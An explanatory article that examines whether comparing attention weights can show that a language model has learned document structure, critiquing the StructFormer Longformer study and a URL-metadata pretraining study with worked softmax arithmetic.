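# Comparing attention scores to test whether a language model has learned document structure

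## Attention weights, document structure and what it means to learn it

Attention weights are numbers that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, computes as it processes text. Each weight sets how much of one piece of text the network mixes into its internal description of another. Researchers can read the weights directly, and many have treated them as evidence of what a model has learned. Some use them to test whether a model has learned document structure, the organisation of a text into titles, sections, subsections and paragraphs. They train one model with information about headings and one without, then compare the attention weights that connect headings to the surrounding words. In *StructFormer*, Ponkshe, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) took higher weights in the model trained with heading information as confirmation that it had learned document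 structure. Whether that inference holds depends partly on how a model computes attention weights and partly on what "learned" means.

### How a model computes attention weights

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used vectors of 512 numbers. It added another vector to each one to encode the token's position, because the network has no other record of word order. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Each layer adds its results to the vectors it received, so a token's vector gains context from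 other tokens as it passes through the layers.

The attention step derives three further vectors from each token's current vector, by multiplying it with three learned matrices. The model matches one token's query against every token's key to work out how strongly to connect them. The value is the content that passes along the connection. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

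Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, with one row per token, and dₖ is the number of entries in a key.

Suppose the heading "Results" is followed by the words "prices rose", each word is one token, and keys have four entries. Let the query of "rose" be (1, 2, 0, 1) and the key of "Results" be (2, 1, 0, 0), both arbitrary. Their dot product is 1×2 + 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×0 = 4, and dividing by √4 gives a raw score of 2. The softmax function then raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total, which is 11.107.

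| Token | Key | Dot product | Raw score | e to that power | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| prices | (0, 1, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |
| rose | (1, 0, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The output for "rose" is the weighted sum of the values: 0.665×(1, 0) + 0.245×(0, 2) + 0.090×(1, 1), or about (0.76, 0.58). A token's contribution therefore depends on both its weight and its value vector. The scores are divided by √dₖ to help training. Dot products of vectors with many dimensions tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where the model barely learns.

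The three weights sum to 1, as they would for any number of tokens, so when one token's weight rises, the combined weight of the others falls. Suppose that further training raises the raw score of "Results" from 2 to 3 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The weight on the heading rises from 0.665 to 0.844, and the weight on "prices" drops from 0.245 to 0.114 even though its raw score is the same. If instead the heading's raw score stays at 2 and that of "prices" falls from 1 to −1, the heading's weight is again 0.844. Someone who sees only the heading's weight cannot tell whether the heading's match became stronger or its neighbour's became weaker. Text length also matters, since the average weight is one third in a text of three tokens and 0.001 in a text of a thousand.

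A layer runs several of these computations in parallel. Each is called a head and has its own matrices, so it produces its own weights. The layer joins the heads' outputs and passes them through one more matrix. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented a widely studied model with 12 layers of 12 heads in its smaller version and 24 layers of 16 heads in its larger one. Even in the smaller version, the attention between a heading and a word consists of 144 weights from the word to the heading and another 144 from the heading to the word. The two directions can differ widely because they use different queries and separate softmax steps. Any study that reports a single figure has chosen among these weights or averaged them.

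### Training objectives and attention patterns

Which tokens can exchange information depends on how the model is trained. To train BERT, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random and had the model predict them from the text on both sides. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and left the other 10% unchanged. They chose this mixture because the mask symbol never appears when the model is later used.

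Next-word training, also called left-to-right or autoregressive training, has the model predict each token from the ones before it. An attention mask, the rule that fixes which tokens may attend to which, keeps the model from using the tokens it has to predict. It sets the raw scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly 0. The text of a section can therefore give weight to its heading, but the heading cannot give weight to the text beneath it, so attention figures from such a model are not directly comparable with those from BERT.

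The training text matters as much as the objective. English Wikipedia supplied 2,500 million of BERT's 3,300 million training words, but Devlin and colleagues removed its lists, tables and headers, so BERT did not learn anything about headings from Wikipedia's own.

With full attention, every token may attend to every other, so computation grows with the square of the document's length. A document of 4,096 tokens has nearly 16.8 million ordered pairs per head. *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) uses a sliding window instead, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of neighbours, half on each side. A window of 256 reduces the count to about one million pairs. Distant tokens can still influence one another indirectly, because each further layer extends the reach by another window.

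Beltagy and colleagues added global tokens for tasks that need a more direct route across the document. A global token attends to the whole input, and every token in the input attends to it. They made the classification token global for text classification and the question tokens global for question answering. Global attention also has its own query, key and value matrices, which start as copies of the ordinary ones and then train separately. Making a token global changes which attention weights can be above zero. With a window of 256, a word 1,000 tokens below an ordinary heading gives that heading a weight of 0 in every layer. If the heading is global, the softmax guarantees it some positive weight, whatever the model has learned.

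### Three kinds of structure in a document

"Structure" has several meanings in work on text. *Document Structure in Long-Document Transformers* (Buchmann, Eichler and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rhetorical, abstract and visual structure.

Rhetorical structure consists of the relations between statements. Mann's *Discourse Structures for Text Generation* introduced a theory in which each region of a text has a central part, the nucleus, and a number of satellites that relate to it. In "The trial ended early. Two patients had fallen ill", the first sentence could be read as the nucleus and the second as a satellite that gives the reason. Nothing in the text marks this relation, so the reader has to infer it.

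Here, "document structure" means abstract structure, the division of a text into sections, paragraphs and lists, unless rhetorical structure is named. Power, Scott and Bouayad-Agha (2003), in *Document Structure*, argued for treating it as a separate level between a text's message and its physical appearance. They noted its similarity to HTML and LaTeX markup, where an author labels a line as a section heading and leaves the typography to the software. Buchmann and colleagues represent it as a graph in which each node has a type, such as section title or paragraph. One set of links connects each node to its parent, and another records reading order. A node's type is separate from its place in the hierarchy, so a model could in principle distinguish headings from paragraphs without having learned which paragraph belongs under which heading.

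Visual structure consists of features such as font size, spacing and position on the page. A publisher can change an article's typeface without changing its sections, and an editor can remove every heading without changing how one sentence gives the reason for another. Evidence that a model tracks one kind of structure is therefore not evidence that it tracks another. For example, an attention head that favours short capitalised lines may be responding only to their appearance.

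### Ways of giving a model a structural signal

Long-document transformers normally receive flattened text, as Buchmann and colleagues note: a plain string of characters in which a heading looks like any other run of words. A structural signal is anything that puts the lost information back. There are several ways to supply one:

- Tags: the HTML or LaTeX commands stay in the text, and the model reads them as ordinary tokens.
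- Special tokens: new vocabulary items stand in front of each element and give its type or its depth in the hierarchy.
- Position embeddings: the model adds a vector for, say, a token's depth to the token's own vector, or adjusts attention according to how two tokens lie relative to each other in the document.
- Attention masks: the structure decides which tokens may attend to which, as when headings become global tokens.
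- Metadata: facts about the whole document, such as its title or source, precede the text.

These methods affect the attention weights differently, even before any learning. Tags and special tokens lengthen the input and take a share of the weights, which sum to 1, so the other tokens receive less on average. An embedding that marks depth doesn't change the number of tokens. A mask can force some weights to zero. Buchmann and colleagues combined special tokens with position embeddings in their experiments because both change only the input layer and are therefore easy to apply to other transformers.

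### Four claims about a model and its headings

To say that a model "has learned document structure" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The model attends to headings | Attention weights on headings, against those on comparable tokens |
| Its vectors encode structure | A probe, a small classifier that reads structure from the model's internal vectors |
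| It uses structure to produce its output | A change in the output when a researcher alters the internal information about structure |
| Training with the structural signal caused the behaviour | Repeated training runs with and without the signal, alike in all other respects |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence and claims about models using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, which covers what occurs together. The next is intervention, which shows what happens when someone changes something. The highest is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. The paper's running example is a model that refuses certain requests. If a classifier can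 predict refusal from the vectors in some layer, refusal is decodable there, but that does not show that the layer computes it. An earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the vectors and the refusal. Attention weights and probes read from an unaltered model are also on the lowest rung.

It is well documented that a model can encode a property without using it. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe after the model and separately from it, so a good score shows that the vectors correlate with the property, but not whether the model uses the property in its predictions. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes recovered a linguistic property well above chance even when its values were random noise with respect to the task the model had learned. Vectors can also hold what the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*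 (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses.

A model can also use document structure without giving headings unusual attention weight. If a position embedding encodes section depth, every token has that information from the start, so low weights on headings are poor evidence that the model hasn't learned the structure.

The causal claim about training raises a separate difficulty because training is partly random, and a single model is only one possible outcome. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times, varying the random starting weights and the order of training examples, so that researchers could separate the effects of a training procedure from the quirks of one model. A real difference between one model trained with headings and one trained without them may therefore be due to this randomness rather than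 to the headings.

Philosophers have asked which of these facts would justify saying that a model represents something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria. The model's internal activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property, since we speak of representation partly to explain errors. A head that reliably gives headings more weight than other tokens arguably meets the information criterion, because its weights could be used to identify the headings, but this doesn't settle whether the other two are met. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion and objects to building the task into the definition, because doing so makes claims about representation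 less general. For headings, the objection has some force, but so does Harding's practice of specifying the task. A model might use sections to answer questions about a paper but not to predict the next word, and saying only that it "represents sections" would hide the difference.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers often present attention weights as a heat map, with the heavily weighted tokens shaded. This can lead readers to conclude that the shaded words caused the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with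 an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

People navigate documents by their headings, so an attention map that highlights headings looks right to a human reader whatever the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgement out of any test of faithfulness, because someone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model. They also exclude human-made answer labels, since these reflect what a model ought to do. Vaswani and colleagues had suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, and reported that many heads seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of sentences. Jacovi and Goldberg make no exception for attention just because it is part of the model's own machinery, and they would check any claim that an explanation is interpretable by design as they would any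 other claim.

Checking whether an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning is hard, because nobody has a record of that reasoning to compare against. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on assumptions, which they describe without defending. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions cannot be faithful. Suppose a model trained with headings and one trained without them made identical predictions but had different attention maps. Under the assumption, the difference would count against attention as an explanation, rather than as the evidence of learned structure a researcher might have hoped for. A researcher can reject the assumption, since two procedures can reach the same answer in different ways.

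*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes local explanations, which account for a particular decision, from global ones, which describe the behaviour of the model as a whole. Most of the argument over attention has concerned local explanations. Attention averaged over many documents is closer to a global explanation, so the objections to local explanations need not apply to it unchanged.

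No agreed test has emerged since. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with measures that rest on different assumptions and give results that vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation would be strictly faithful, since any explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some inputs. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs. On that view, one head's weights could explain fairly well how a model finds the right section of a contract but poorly how it completes a sentence.

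## Two models trained with and without heading information: the StructFormer study

In a study posted in November 2024, Ponkshe and colleagues trained two language models on the same scientific papers and marked the headings for only one of them, which they called StructFormer. An unrelated model with the same name, by Shen, Tay and colleagues (2020), infers the grammatical structure of sentences.

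Both of the 2024 models are Longformers, with a sliding window and optional global tokens. Beltagy and colleagues used only the sliding window during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. They added global tokens when they adapted the model to particular tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues wanted to see how using global tokens during pretraining would affect the model. Headings seemed good candidates for global tokens because they summarise the text beneath them and guide readers through a document.

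The StructFormer researchers believed that nobody had explored this before, but *ETC* (2020) describes a model pretrained with global tokens that each summarised a sentence. Its developers hid every word of some sentences, left the summary tokens in place and trained the model to predict the internal vectors of the hidden text. StructFormer adds the use of headings as the global tokens, which also makes the study relevant to document structure.

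### Marking the headings

The training text came from the LaTeX source files of 1,129,787 papers from 2000 to 2018 on arXiv, an online repository of research. LaTeX marks headings with commands, so a program can find them without guessing from the layout. Ponkshe and colleagues removed comments, figures, tables and equations, then extracted the title, the abstract and each division of the text down to single paragraphs. They recorded whether each word belonged to a heading or a paragraph, and kept that label when they split the words into tokens.

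The papers averaged 15,266 tokens and 14 headings. The researchers kept those with 2,000 to 12,000 tokens and trained on 100,000 of them. Longformer accepts 4,096 tokens at a time, and the researchers do not state whether they cut longer papers short or split them. Cutting them short would have removed many of the later headings.

The stored files preserved the nesting of sections and subsections, but the training signal only marked each heading token with a 1 and every other token with a 0. A paper's title and the heading of a minor subsection therefore received the same mark. Like the plain model, StructFormer could learn which subsections belong to which section only from the text.

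### The two training runs

Ponkshe and colleagues used the base version of Longformer with a window of 256, so an ordinary token could attend to itself and to 128 tokens on each side. Every heading token was global in StructFormer, while the plain model had no global tokens. Both models trained for 9,000 "runs" (presumably training steps) on filling in hidden words, and training took 16 hours per model.

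This design is more careful than comparing two models that happen to be available, because the documents, architecture, objective and amount of training were all the same. That rules out many possible explanations for a difference in results. Ponkshe and colleagues describe the structure-aware pretraining as the only difference between the models.

The plain model still read the headings as ordinary text, so it could have learned on its own that "Introduction" tends to appear at the start of a section. Comparing marked with unmarked headings can therefore show, at most, what the marking added. If the plain model had already learned a lot about headings, that addition would look small.

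### The attention measurement

For the test, Ponkshe and colleagues collected section headings and the few sentences after each one from papers posted in 2023. The training papers ended in 2018, so neither model could have memorised these passages. The researchers marked keywords in the sentences by hand, choosing words they considered critical for preserving the context throughout the document. The average attention weight between headings and keywords was more than 20% higher in StructFormer than in the other model.

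The researchers also described the general attention patterns. In the plain model, attention was relatively uniform across the window, with a bias towards the most recent words. StructFormer concentrated its attention on particular tokens, and headings consistently received high weights. Some of this description fits the experiment poorly, though the wording may just be loose. It refers to recent words and to tokens that matter for predicting the next word, but both models learned to fill in gaps from the text on either side, so they had no next word to predict and no reading direction to make some words more recent than others.

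From these results the researchers concluded that StructFormer had learned "not just natural language, but also the structure of documents", by identifying the heading tokens. But in their limitations section they called the findings preliminary and planned a more detailed study of attention patterns. They also left probes of the model's internal vectors and a study of its outputs on carefully chosen sentences for future work. The study therefore has no experiment that tests whether StructFormer uses what it may have learned about headings.

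### Prediction and information extraction

On papers held back from training, Ponkshe and colleagues measured 2.21 bits per character for StructFormer and 2.31 for the plain model. This measure reflects how poorly a model predicts hidden text, so lower is better. For scale, Beltagy and colleagues' Longformer improved from 1.957 to 1.753 in its first 2,000 training updates, on a different collection of documents. The gap between StructFormer and the plain model is less than half that improvement.

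The researchers suggested that marking the headings may have taught StructFormer to tell headings from paragraphs, which would help it handle the abrupt change from a heading to the sentence below. That is plausible, but they do not say whether they also marked the headings during this test. If they did, StructFormer had information about the test papers that the plain model lacked, and it could have predicted better without having learned to recognise a heading.

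They then adapted both models to a harder task from *SciREX* (Jain, van Zuylen and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 438 machine learning papers in which annotators marked every mention of a dataset, metric, task or method. A system has to find these mentions and group those that refer to the same thing. It then decides which groups are salient, meaning they are part of the paper's reported results. A dataset that appears only in the discussion of earlier work is not salient. Finally, it links salient items in pairs or in sets of four that combine a dataset, a metric, a task and a method.

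The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a system's answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that the system finds). The last column gives the scores of the baseline system that Jain and colleagues built.

| SciREX task | StructFormer | Plain Longformer | SciREX baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient clusters | 0.342 | 0.318 | 0.307 |
| Relations between two items | 0.089 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
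| Relations among four items | 0.0037 | 0.0025 | 0.0080 |

StructFormer beat the plain model on all three tasks but scored below the baseline on both kinds of relation. Its precision on four-item relations was 0.0019, so fewer than one in 500 of the relations it proposed were correct. Ponkshe and colleagues attributed the low scores to the many spurious clusters that the earlier steps pass on.

The weakness matters because understanding document structure should help most with relations. Jain and colleagues found that 55% of the four-item relations in the papers they studied span more than one section, compared with 20% of the two-item relations. Their baseline also receives some document structure, since it encodes each section separately before another network combines the results. Ponkshe and colleagues replaced the baseline's encoder with their own models. They do not state whether they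 kept the division into sections, or whether headings had global attention at this stage. If they kept the division, tokens could not attend to a heading in another section.

The clearest gain is in salient clusters, 0.024 over the plain model. Ponkshe and colleagues considered this a significant contribution from the structural signal. They described the plain model's lead of 0.011 over the baseline, about half as large, as not considerable. Without repeated runs, there is no way to tell how large a difference chance could plausibly produce.

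### Scores on short texts

GLUE, a collection of language tests on short texts, gives a rough idea of how far the two models differ when headings are irrelevant.

| GLUE test | What the model judges | Plain Longformer | StructFormer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Grammatical acceptability | 0.502 | 0.469 | −0.033 |
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.871 | 0.856 | −0.015 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 0.870 | 0.900 | +0.030 |
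| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 0.599 | 0.574 | −0.025 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.908 | 0.910 | +0.002 |
| SST-2 | Positive or negative sentiment | 0.928 | 0.933 | +0.005 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 0.867 | 0.870 | +0.003 |

StructFormer scores higher on four tests and lower on three. Ponkshe and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that marking headings does not damage a model's general abilities. But the sentences in these tests have no sections, so gaps of around 0.03 in either direction must come from chance or a broader side effect of the training, not from better use of headings. The gain of 0.024 in salient clusters is no larger than these gaps, although scores on different tests are not strictly comparable.

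### What global attention adds besides headings

Giving headings global attention marks them for the model, but it also changes how information can travel. In the plain model, information moves at most 128 tokens in either direction per layer, or 1,536 tokens over the 12 layers of the base Longformer, so a word 2,000 tokens away cannot affect a prediction. In StructFormer, information from that word can reach a heading in one layer and pass from the heading to the position being predicted in the next. Any global token, even a comma, would open the same route.

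Beltagy and colleagues measured the effect of such routes on WikiHop, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several documents. They made the tokens of the question and the candidate answers global. Accuracy was 73.8%, and it fell to 65.5% when they removed global attention together with its separate matrices. Removing only the matrices lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. WikiHop has no headings to learn, so StructFormer's better predictions could be due largely to its extra routes.

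The separate matrices create another difference between the models. In Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_longformer* (2020), a widely used implementation, the program uses the global query, key and value matrices when a global token attends to the rest of the text. When an ordinary token attends to a global one, the program uses the ordinary matrices and computes a single softmax over the global tokens and the window together. If a text has no global tokens, it never uses the global matrices.

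In this implementation, each layer of the base model has three global matrices of 768 by 768 parameters, plus 768 more parameters per matrix, for a total of about 21.3 million over 12 layers. Training adjusted these parameters in StructFormer but not in the plain model. So although the two models have the same architecture, only StructFormer had extra parameters trained for the attention that the study set out to measure.

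Other work suggests that global status can by itself make text more influential. In *The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers*, Qin, Feng and Van Durme (2023) adapted Longformer to answer questions about long documents, with and without global attention on the question. On TriviaQA, global attention raised the F1 score from 63.7 to 73.0. They then used gradients to measure how much a small change to each token's vector would change the model's error. The question accounted for a larger share of this sensitivity when its tokens were global.

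Qin and colleagues concluded that global attention can make such guiding text "more attended". They hadn't specially trained their models to recognize questions before marking them. StructFormer's headings may also have gained attention because they were global, regardless of what the model had learned about their place in the document. But a question is the most important text in a question-answering task, so the result doesn't show that arbitrary tokens would benefit as much. And when Qin and colleagues made both the questions and the candidate answers global on another collection, QuALITY, accuracy fell slightly, from 31.2% to 29.9%. Training a third model with randomly chosen global tokens would separate the two explanations.

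### How the mask changes weights without learning

The attention mask also changes the weights directly. Suppose that every raw score is the same, so each token divides its attention equally among the tokens it can attend to. Take a document of 4,096 tokens in which 100 heading tokens, about as many as in a paper with 14 headings of seven tokens each, lie outside a given word's window.

In the plain model, the word divides its attention among 257 tokens. Global headings add another 100, for a total of 357. They also let a heading token attend to all 4,096 tokens instead of 257.

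| Attention weight | No global tokens | Headings global |
|---|---|---|
| From a word to a heading token in its window | 1/257 = 0.0039 | 1/357 = 0.0028 |
| From a word to a heading token outside its window | 0 | 1/357 = 0.0028 |
| From a heading token to a word in its window | 1/257 = 0.0039 | 1/4,096 = 0.0002 |
| From a heading token to a word outside its window | 0 | 1/4,096 = 0.0002 |

None of these differences reflects learning, yet some are far larger than 20%. The mask raises the weights between distant tokens from zero and lowers the weights between nearby ones, so its effect on an average depends on how many pairs of each kind the average includes. Suppose a researcher averages the weights from words to headings, and 40% of the pairs are too far apart to fit in the attention window. Without global tokens, the average is 0.6 × 0.0039, or about 0.0023. With global headings, it is 0.0028,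 which is 20% higher.

Ponkshe and colleagues probably had few distant pairs, because their keywords came from the sentences just after each heading. In that case, the mask more likely made their result smaller. If they gave the models whole papers, a heading's attention in StructFormer was spread over as many as 4,096 tokens. For a nearby keyword to receive 20% more than 1/257, its raw score would then have to exceed the others by about 3. Such a strong preference would be considerably better evidence of learning than the 20% figure suggests.

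If the researchers gave the models only the short passages, the mask had almost no effect on reach. In a passage of 100 tokens, every token is within 128 places of every other, so both models divide their attention among the same 100 tokens. The researchers do not report how long the passages were or whether they gave them to the models without other text. The same 20% could therefore result from the mask, a modest learned preference, or a strong one that the mask partly conceals.

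### The size of a 20% increase

Suppose now that the mask and the number of reachable tokens stay the same, and that only one token's raw score changes. If its attention weight is w, raising that weight by 20% requires the raw score to rise by

ln 1.2 + ln((1 − w) / (1 − 1.2w))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is close to zero when w is small, which leaves ln 1.2, or about 0.18. A token with a weight of 0.0039 would go up to 0.0047. For a token that already has half of the attention, the required rise is larger, about 0.41, because the softmax has to take so much weight from the others.

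Each head in the base model has queries and keys with 64 entries, so it divides their dot products by 8. A rise of 0.18 in the raw score therefore corresponds to a rise of about 1.5 in the dot product. Whether that is unusual depends on how much these scores vary between training runs with different random seeds, which Ponkshe and colleagues do not report.

StructFormer also does not report the two averages behind the percentage. An increase from 0.004 to 0.0048 and one from 0.20 to 0.24 are both 20%, but the second is fifty times as large in absolute terms. The paper also omits how many headings, keywords and papers were in the test, and how many people chose the keywords. A few dozen passages with similar headings would support a much weaker generalisation than several thousand from different fields.

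The same average could also result from very different changes inside the model. The base Longformer has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. If every head initially gave keywords and headings an average weight of 0.0039, a 20% rise in the overall average could come from a single head rising to about 0.12 while the rest stayed the same, or from all 144 rising slightly. A single specialised head would be more interesting, since researchers could examine what it responds to. The study's one illustration comes from the last layer, but the researchers do not specify which layers or heads they averaged.

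### Headings compared with other tokens

A general sharpening of attention could produce the same increase. Ponkshe and colleagues observed that the plain model's attention was fairly uniform and StructFormer's more concentrated. For example, if a head gives one of 257 tokens a raw score of 1 and all the others 0, that token has an attention weight of 0.0105. If training multiplies every raw score by 1.2, the weight rises to 0.0128, an increase of 22%, even though the raw scores keep the same proportions to one another.

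That change would raise the weight of any token that already had a high weight in that head, whether it was a heading, a technical term or a full stop. Linking the increase to headings would require the same measurement for comparable tokens that are not headings, such as the first words of paragraphs. Ponkshe and colleagues report that headings received high attention in StructFormer, but they give no figures for other tokens and do not compare keywords with the unmarked words around them. A heading may also have a high weight because it serves as an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but adds little content to the result.

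The choice of pairs also limits the conclusion. Each heading in the test stands just above its own keywords, so a model could favour it simply because it is close or shares their topic. The average over headings and their own keywords also cannot distinguish a model that has learned which text belongs under which heading from one that has learned only that headings are useful. Testing whether StructFormer connects headings with the right sections would require comparing a keyword's attention to its own heading with its attention to another section's heading at a similar distance.

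### The direction of attention and the mask during the test

Ponkshe and colleagues describe both directions of attention between headings and keywords. When they describe the general patterns, they write that headings received high scores, which is attention towards headings. For the illustration from the last layer, they write that the heading attends more to the keywords, which is attention from headings. They do not specify whether the figure of 20% represents one of these directions or some mixture of the two.

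This matters more in Longformer than in most models because the two directions of attention use different matrices when headings are global. The researchers do not report whether they kept the headings global while reading the weights, which also matters. The table shows how Hugging Face's implementation would compute StructFormer's weights in each case.

| Weight in StructFormer | Headings global during the test | No global tokens during the test |
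|---|---|---|
| From keyword to heading | Ordinary matrices; softmax over the window and all headings | Ordinary matrices; softmax over the window only |
| From heading to keyword | Global matrices; softmax over the whole text | Ordinary matrices; softmax over the window only |

If the headings were global, the researchers supplied their positions along with the test passages. StructFormer then did not have to identify the headings, so its attention weights cannot confirm that it had learned to. At most, they could show that it had learned to use tokens the researchers had marked.

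Without global tokens, the attention from keywords to headings would be much better evidence, because both models would receive identical input and use the same kind of matrices. A higher weight in StructFormer would mean that training with marked headings had made it attend more to headings, even when only their words and position identified them. That result would best fit the researchers' conclusion, if it held in comparison with other tokens and across seeds.

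Attention in the opposite direction, from headings to keywords, would be harder to interpret. During StructFormer's training, the program computed ordinary attention for each heading and then overwrote the result with the output of the global matrices. In a code comment, the Hugging Face developers describe the discarded weights as filler values. Those weights never affected a prediction, so training did not optimize them. With global attention switched off, the measured weights from headings to keywords would come from a part of the model that StructFormer never used for headings.

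The implementation stores the attention of ordinary tokens in one array and that of global tokens in another, and sets a global token's own entries in the first array to zero. A researcher who looked only in the first array would wrongly conclude that there was no attention from StructFormer's headings to any keyword. Ponkshe and colleagues found an increase, so if they used this software, they evidently did not make this mistake for the headings' own attention. But two people could extract different figures from the same pair of models, and the published description is not detailed enough for anyone to repeat the measurement exactly.

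### Later versions

The details have not appeared since. A December 2024 copy of the repository record for the StructFormer paper lists only the version of 25 November. In October 2025, Ponkshe and colleagues' project page gave the same results and listed no later version or follow-up. It repeated the attention illustration with a caption about stronger relationships "between document headers and relevant content", which does not specify the direction of attention. For SciREX, the page compared StructFormer only with the baseline. It omitted the comparison with the plain Longformer, the only one that isolates the effect of giving headings global attention.

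## Comparisons where the structure is in the training text or the prompt

StructFormer's attention mask changed which tokens could attend to a heading, so its attention weights could differ from the plain model's without any learning. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the attention mechanism the same and putting the structural information in the text. Some add it to the training text and compare the resulting models, while others add it only to the prompt and compare one model's behaviour on two inputs.

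### Web addresses in front of training documents

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter language models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. For some models, they put each page's web address before its text. An address is metadata rather than a heading, but it carries similar information. In https://en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Metadata, the domain (en.wikipedia.org) suggests what kind of document follows, and the suffix (/wiki/Metadata) gives its topic. The prefix (https://) carries almost no information because it is the same for nearly every page.

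The researchers then gave the trained model 100 documents with their addresses and averaged the attention weights over all heads in each of the 16 layers. Most of the attention to the address went to the prefix, which Fan and colleagues identified as an attention sink.

If attention showed which part of the address mattered, training with "https://" alone should have kept most of the benefit. Fan and colleagues tested this by training three more models, each with only one part of the address. The table gives average scores on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning.

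| Text in front of each training document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 46.7 |
| Empty opening and closing markers | 46.7 |
| Prefix only | 46.6 |
| Suffix only | 46.9 |
| Domain only | 47.2 |
| Full address | 47.7 |

The prefix of the address brought no improvement on its own. The domain and the suffix each brought some, although they received little attention, and Fan and colleagues concluded that they supply complementary information. A reader judging by this model's attention map would have wrongly picked the prefix as the most useful part.

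The experiment shows that the prefix alone is not enough to produce the benefit. It does not show whether the prefix is necessary, because no model was trained with both the domain and suffix but without "https://". In the earlier *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on addresses that, in their examples, have no prefix. The average score on ten tests rose from 55.7 to 56.8 with the domain and suffix, and to 56.7 with the domain alone. A gain of about one point is therefore possible without "https://", although the label "URL:" came before each address and may have served as a sink instead.

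Fan and colleagues report in their appendix that training error fell almost as fast with the suffix alone as with the full address. They attribute this to the model copying words from the suffix, which often summarises the page. Their main text instead reports the fast fall for the prefix, which does not fit this explanation and looks like a mistake. Of the three parts, the suffix therefore ranked first on training error, the domain on test scores and the prefix on attention.

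The attention measurements and the test scores also came from different inputs. The researchers measured attention with an address in front of the document, but ran the nine tests with a pair of empty markers in place of the address. The test scores therefore reflect lasting changes that the addresses made to the model during training, not attention to an address during the tests.

### How firm the score differences are

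The full address raises the score by only one point, and the suffix raises it by 0.2. Fan and colleagues say that in their main comparison of metadata types, which includes the full address, they repeated a training run with three random seeds only if the configuration beat standard training on average, and they reported the mean. They describe the models for the three parts of the address only as three runs, so the domain and suffix scores may each come from a single model. The prefix did not beat standard training, so it would have had only one run under this rule.

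Under this rule, a second and third run can correct a lucky first score, but a configuration with an unlucky first score is never rerun. The researchers also do not report how much scores varied between seeds. If single runs had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the gap of 1.1 between the prefix and the full address would be about three times the standard deviation of that difference, while the gap of 0.2 between the suffix and standard training would be about half of one. On that assumption, the finding that the prefix fails is fairly secure, but the finding that the suffix contributes on its own is not.

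Scores on individual tests are less stable than the average. Adding two empty markers left the average unchanged at 46.7 but lowered the score on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, from 45.1 to 43.5. A researcher who looked only at that test might have tried to explain why the markers impair everyday reasoning.

### Meta tokens

Fan and colleagues also tried tokens that had no meaning at the start of training. They added five new "meta tokens" to the vocabulary and placed the same five in front of 90% of the training sequences. The average score was 47.1, compared with 46.7 for empty markers. Since the tokens never varied, they carried no information about any particular document. The researchers suspected that the useful information was in how strongly each document's tokens attended to them.

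To test this, they used a language model to write documents of low, medium and high quality. They recorded the last-layer attention from the first 100 tokens of each document to the five meta tokens, and treated each document's weights as the coordinates of a point. Documents of different quality were further apart, on average, than documents of the same quality. The fourth meta token also received markedly less attention in high-quality documents. The same analysis showed no clear separation between five topics or between four formats.

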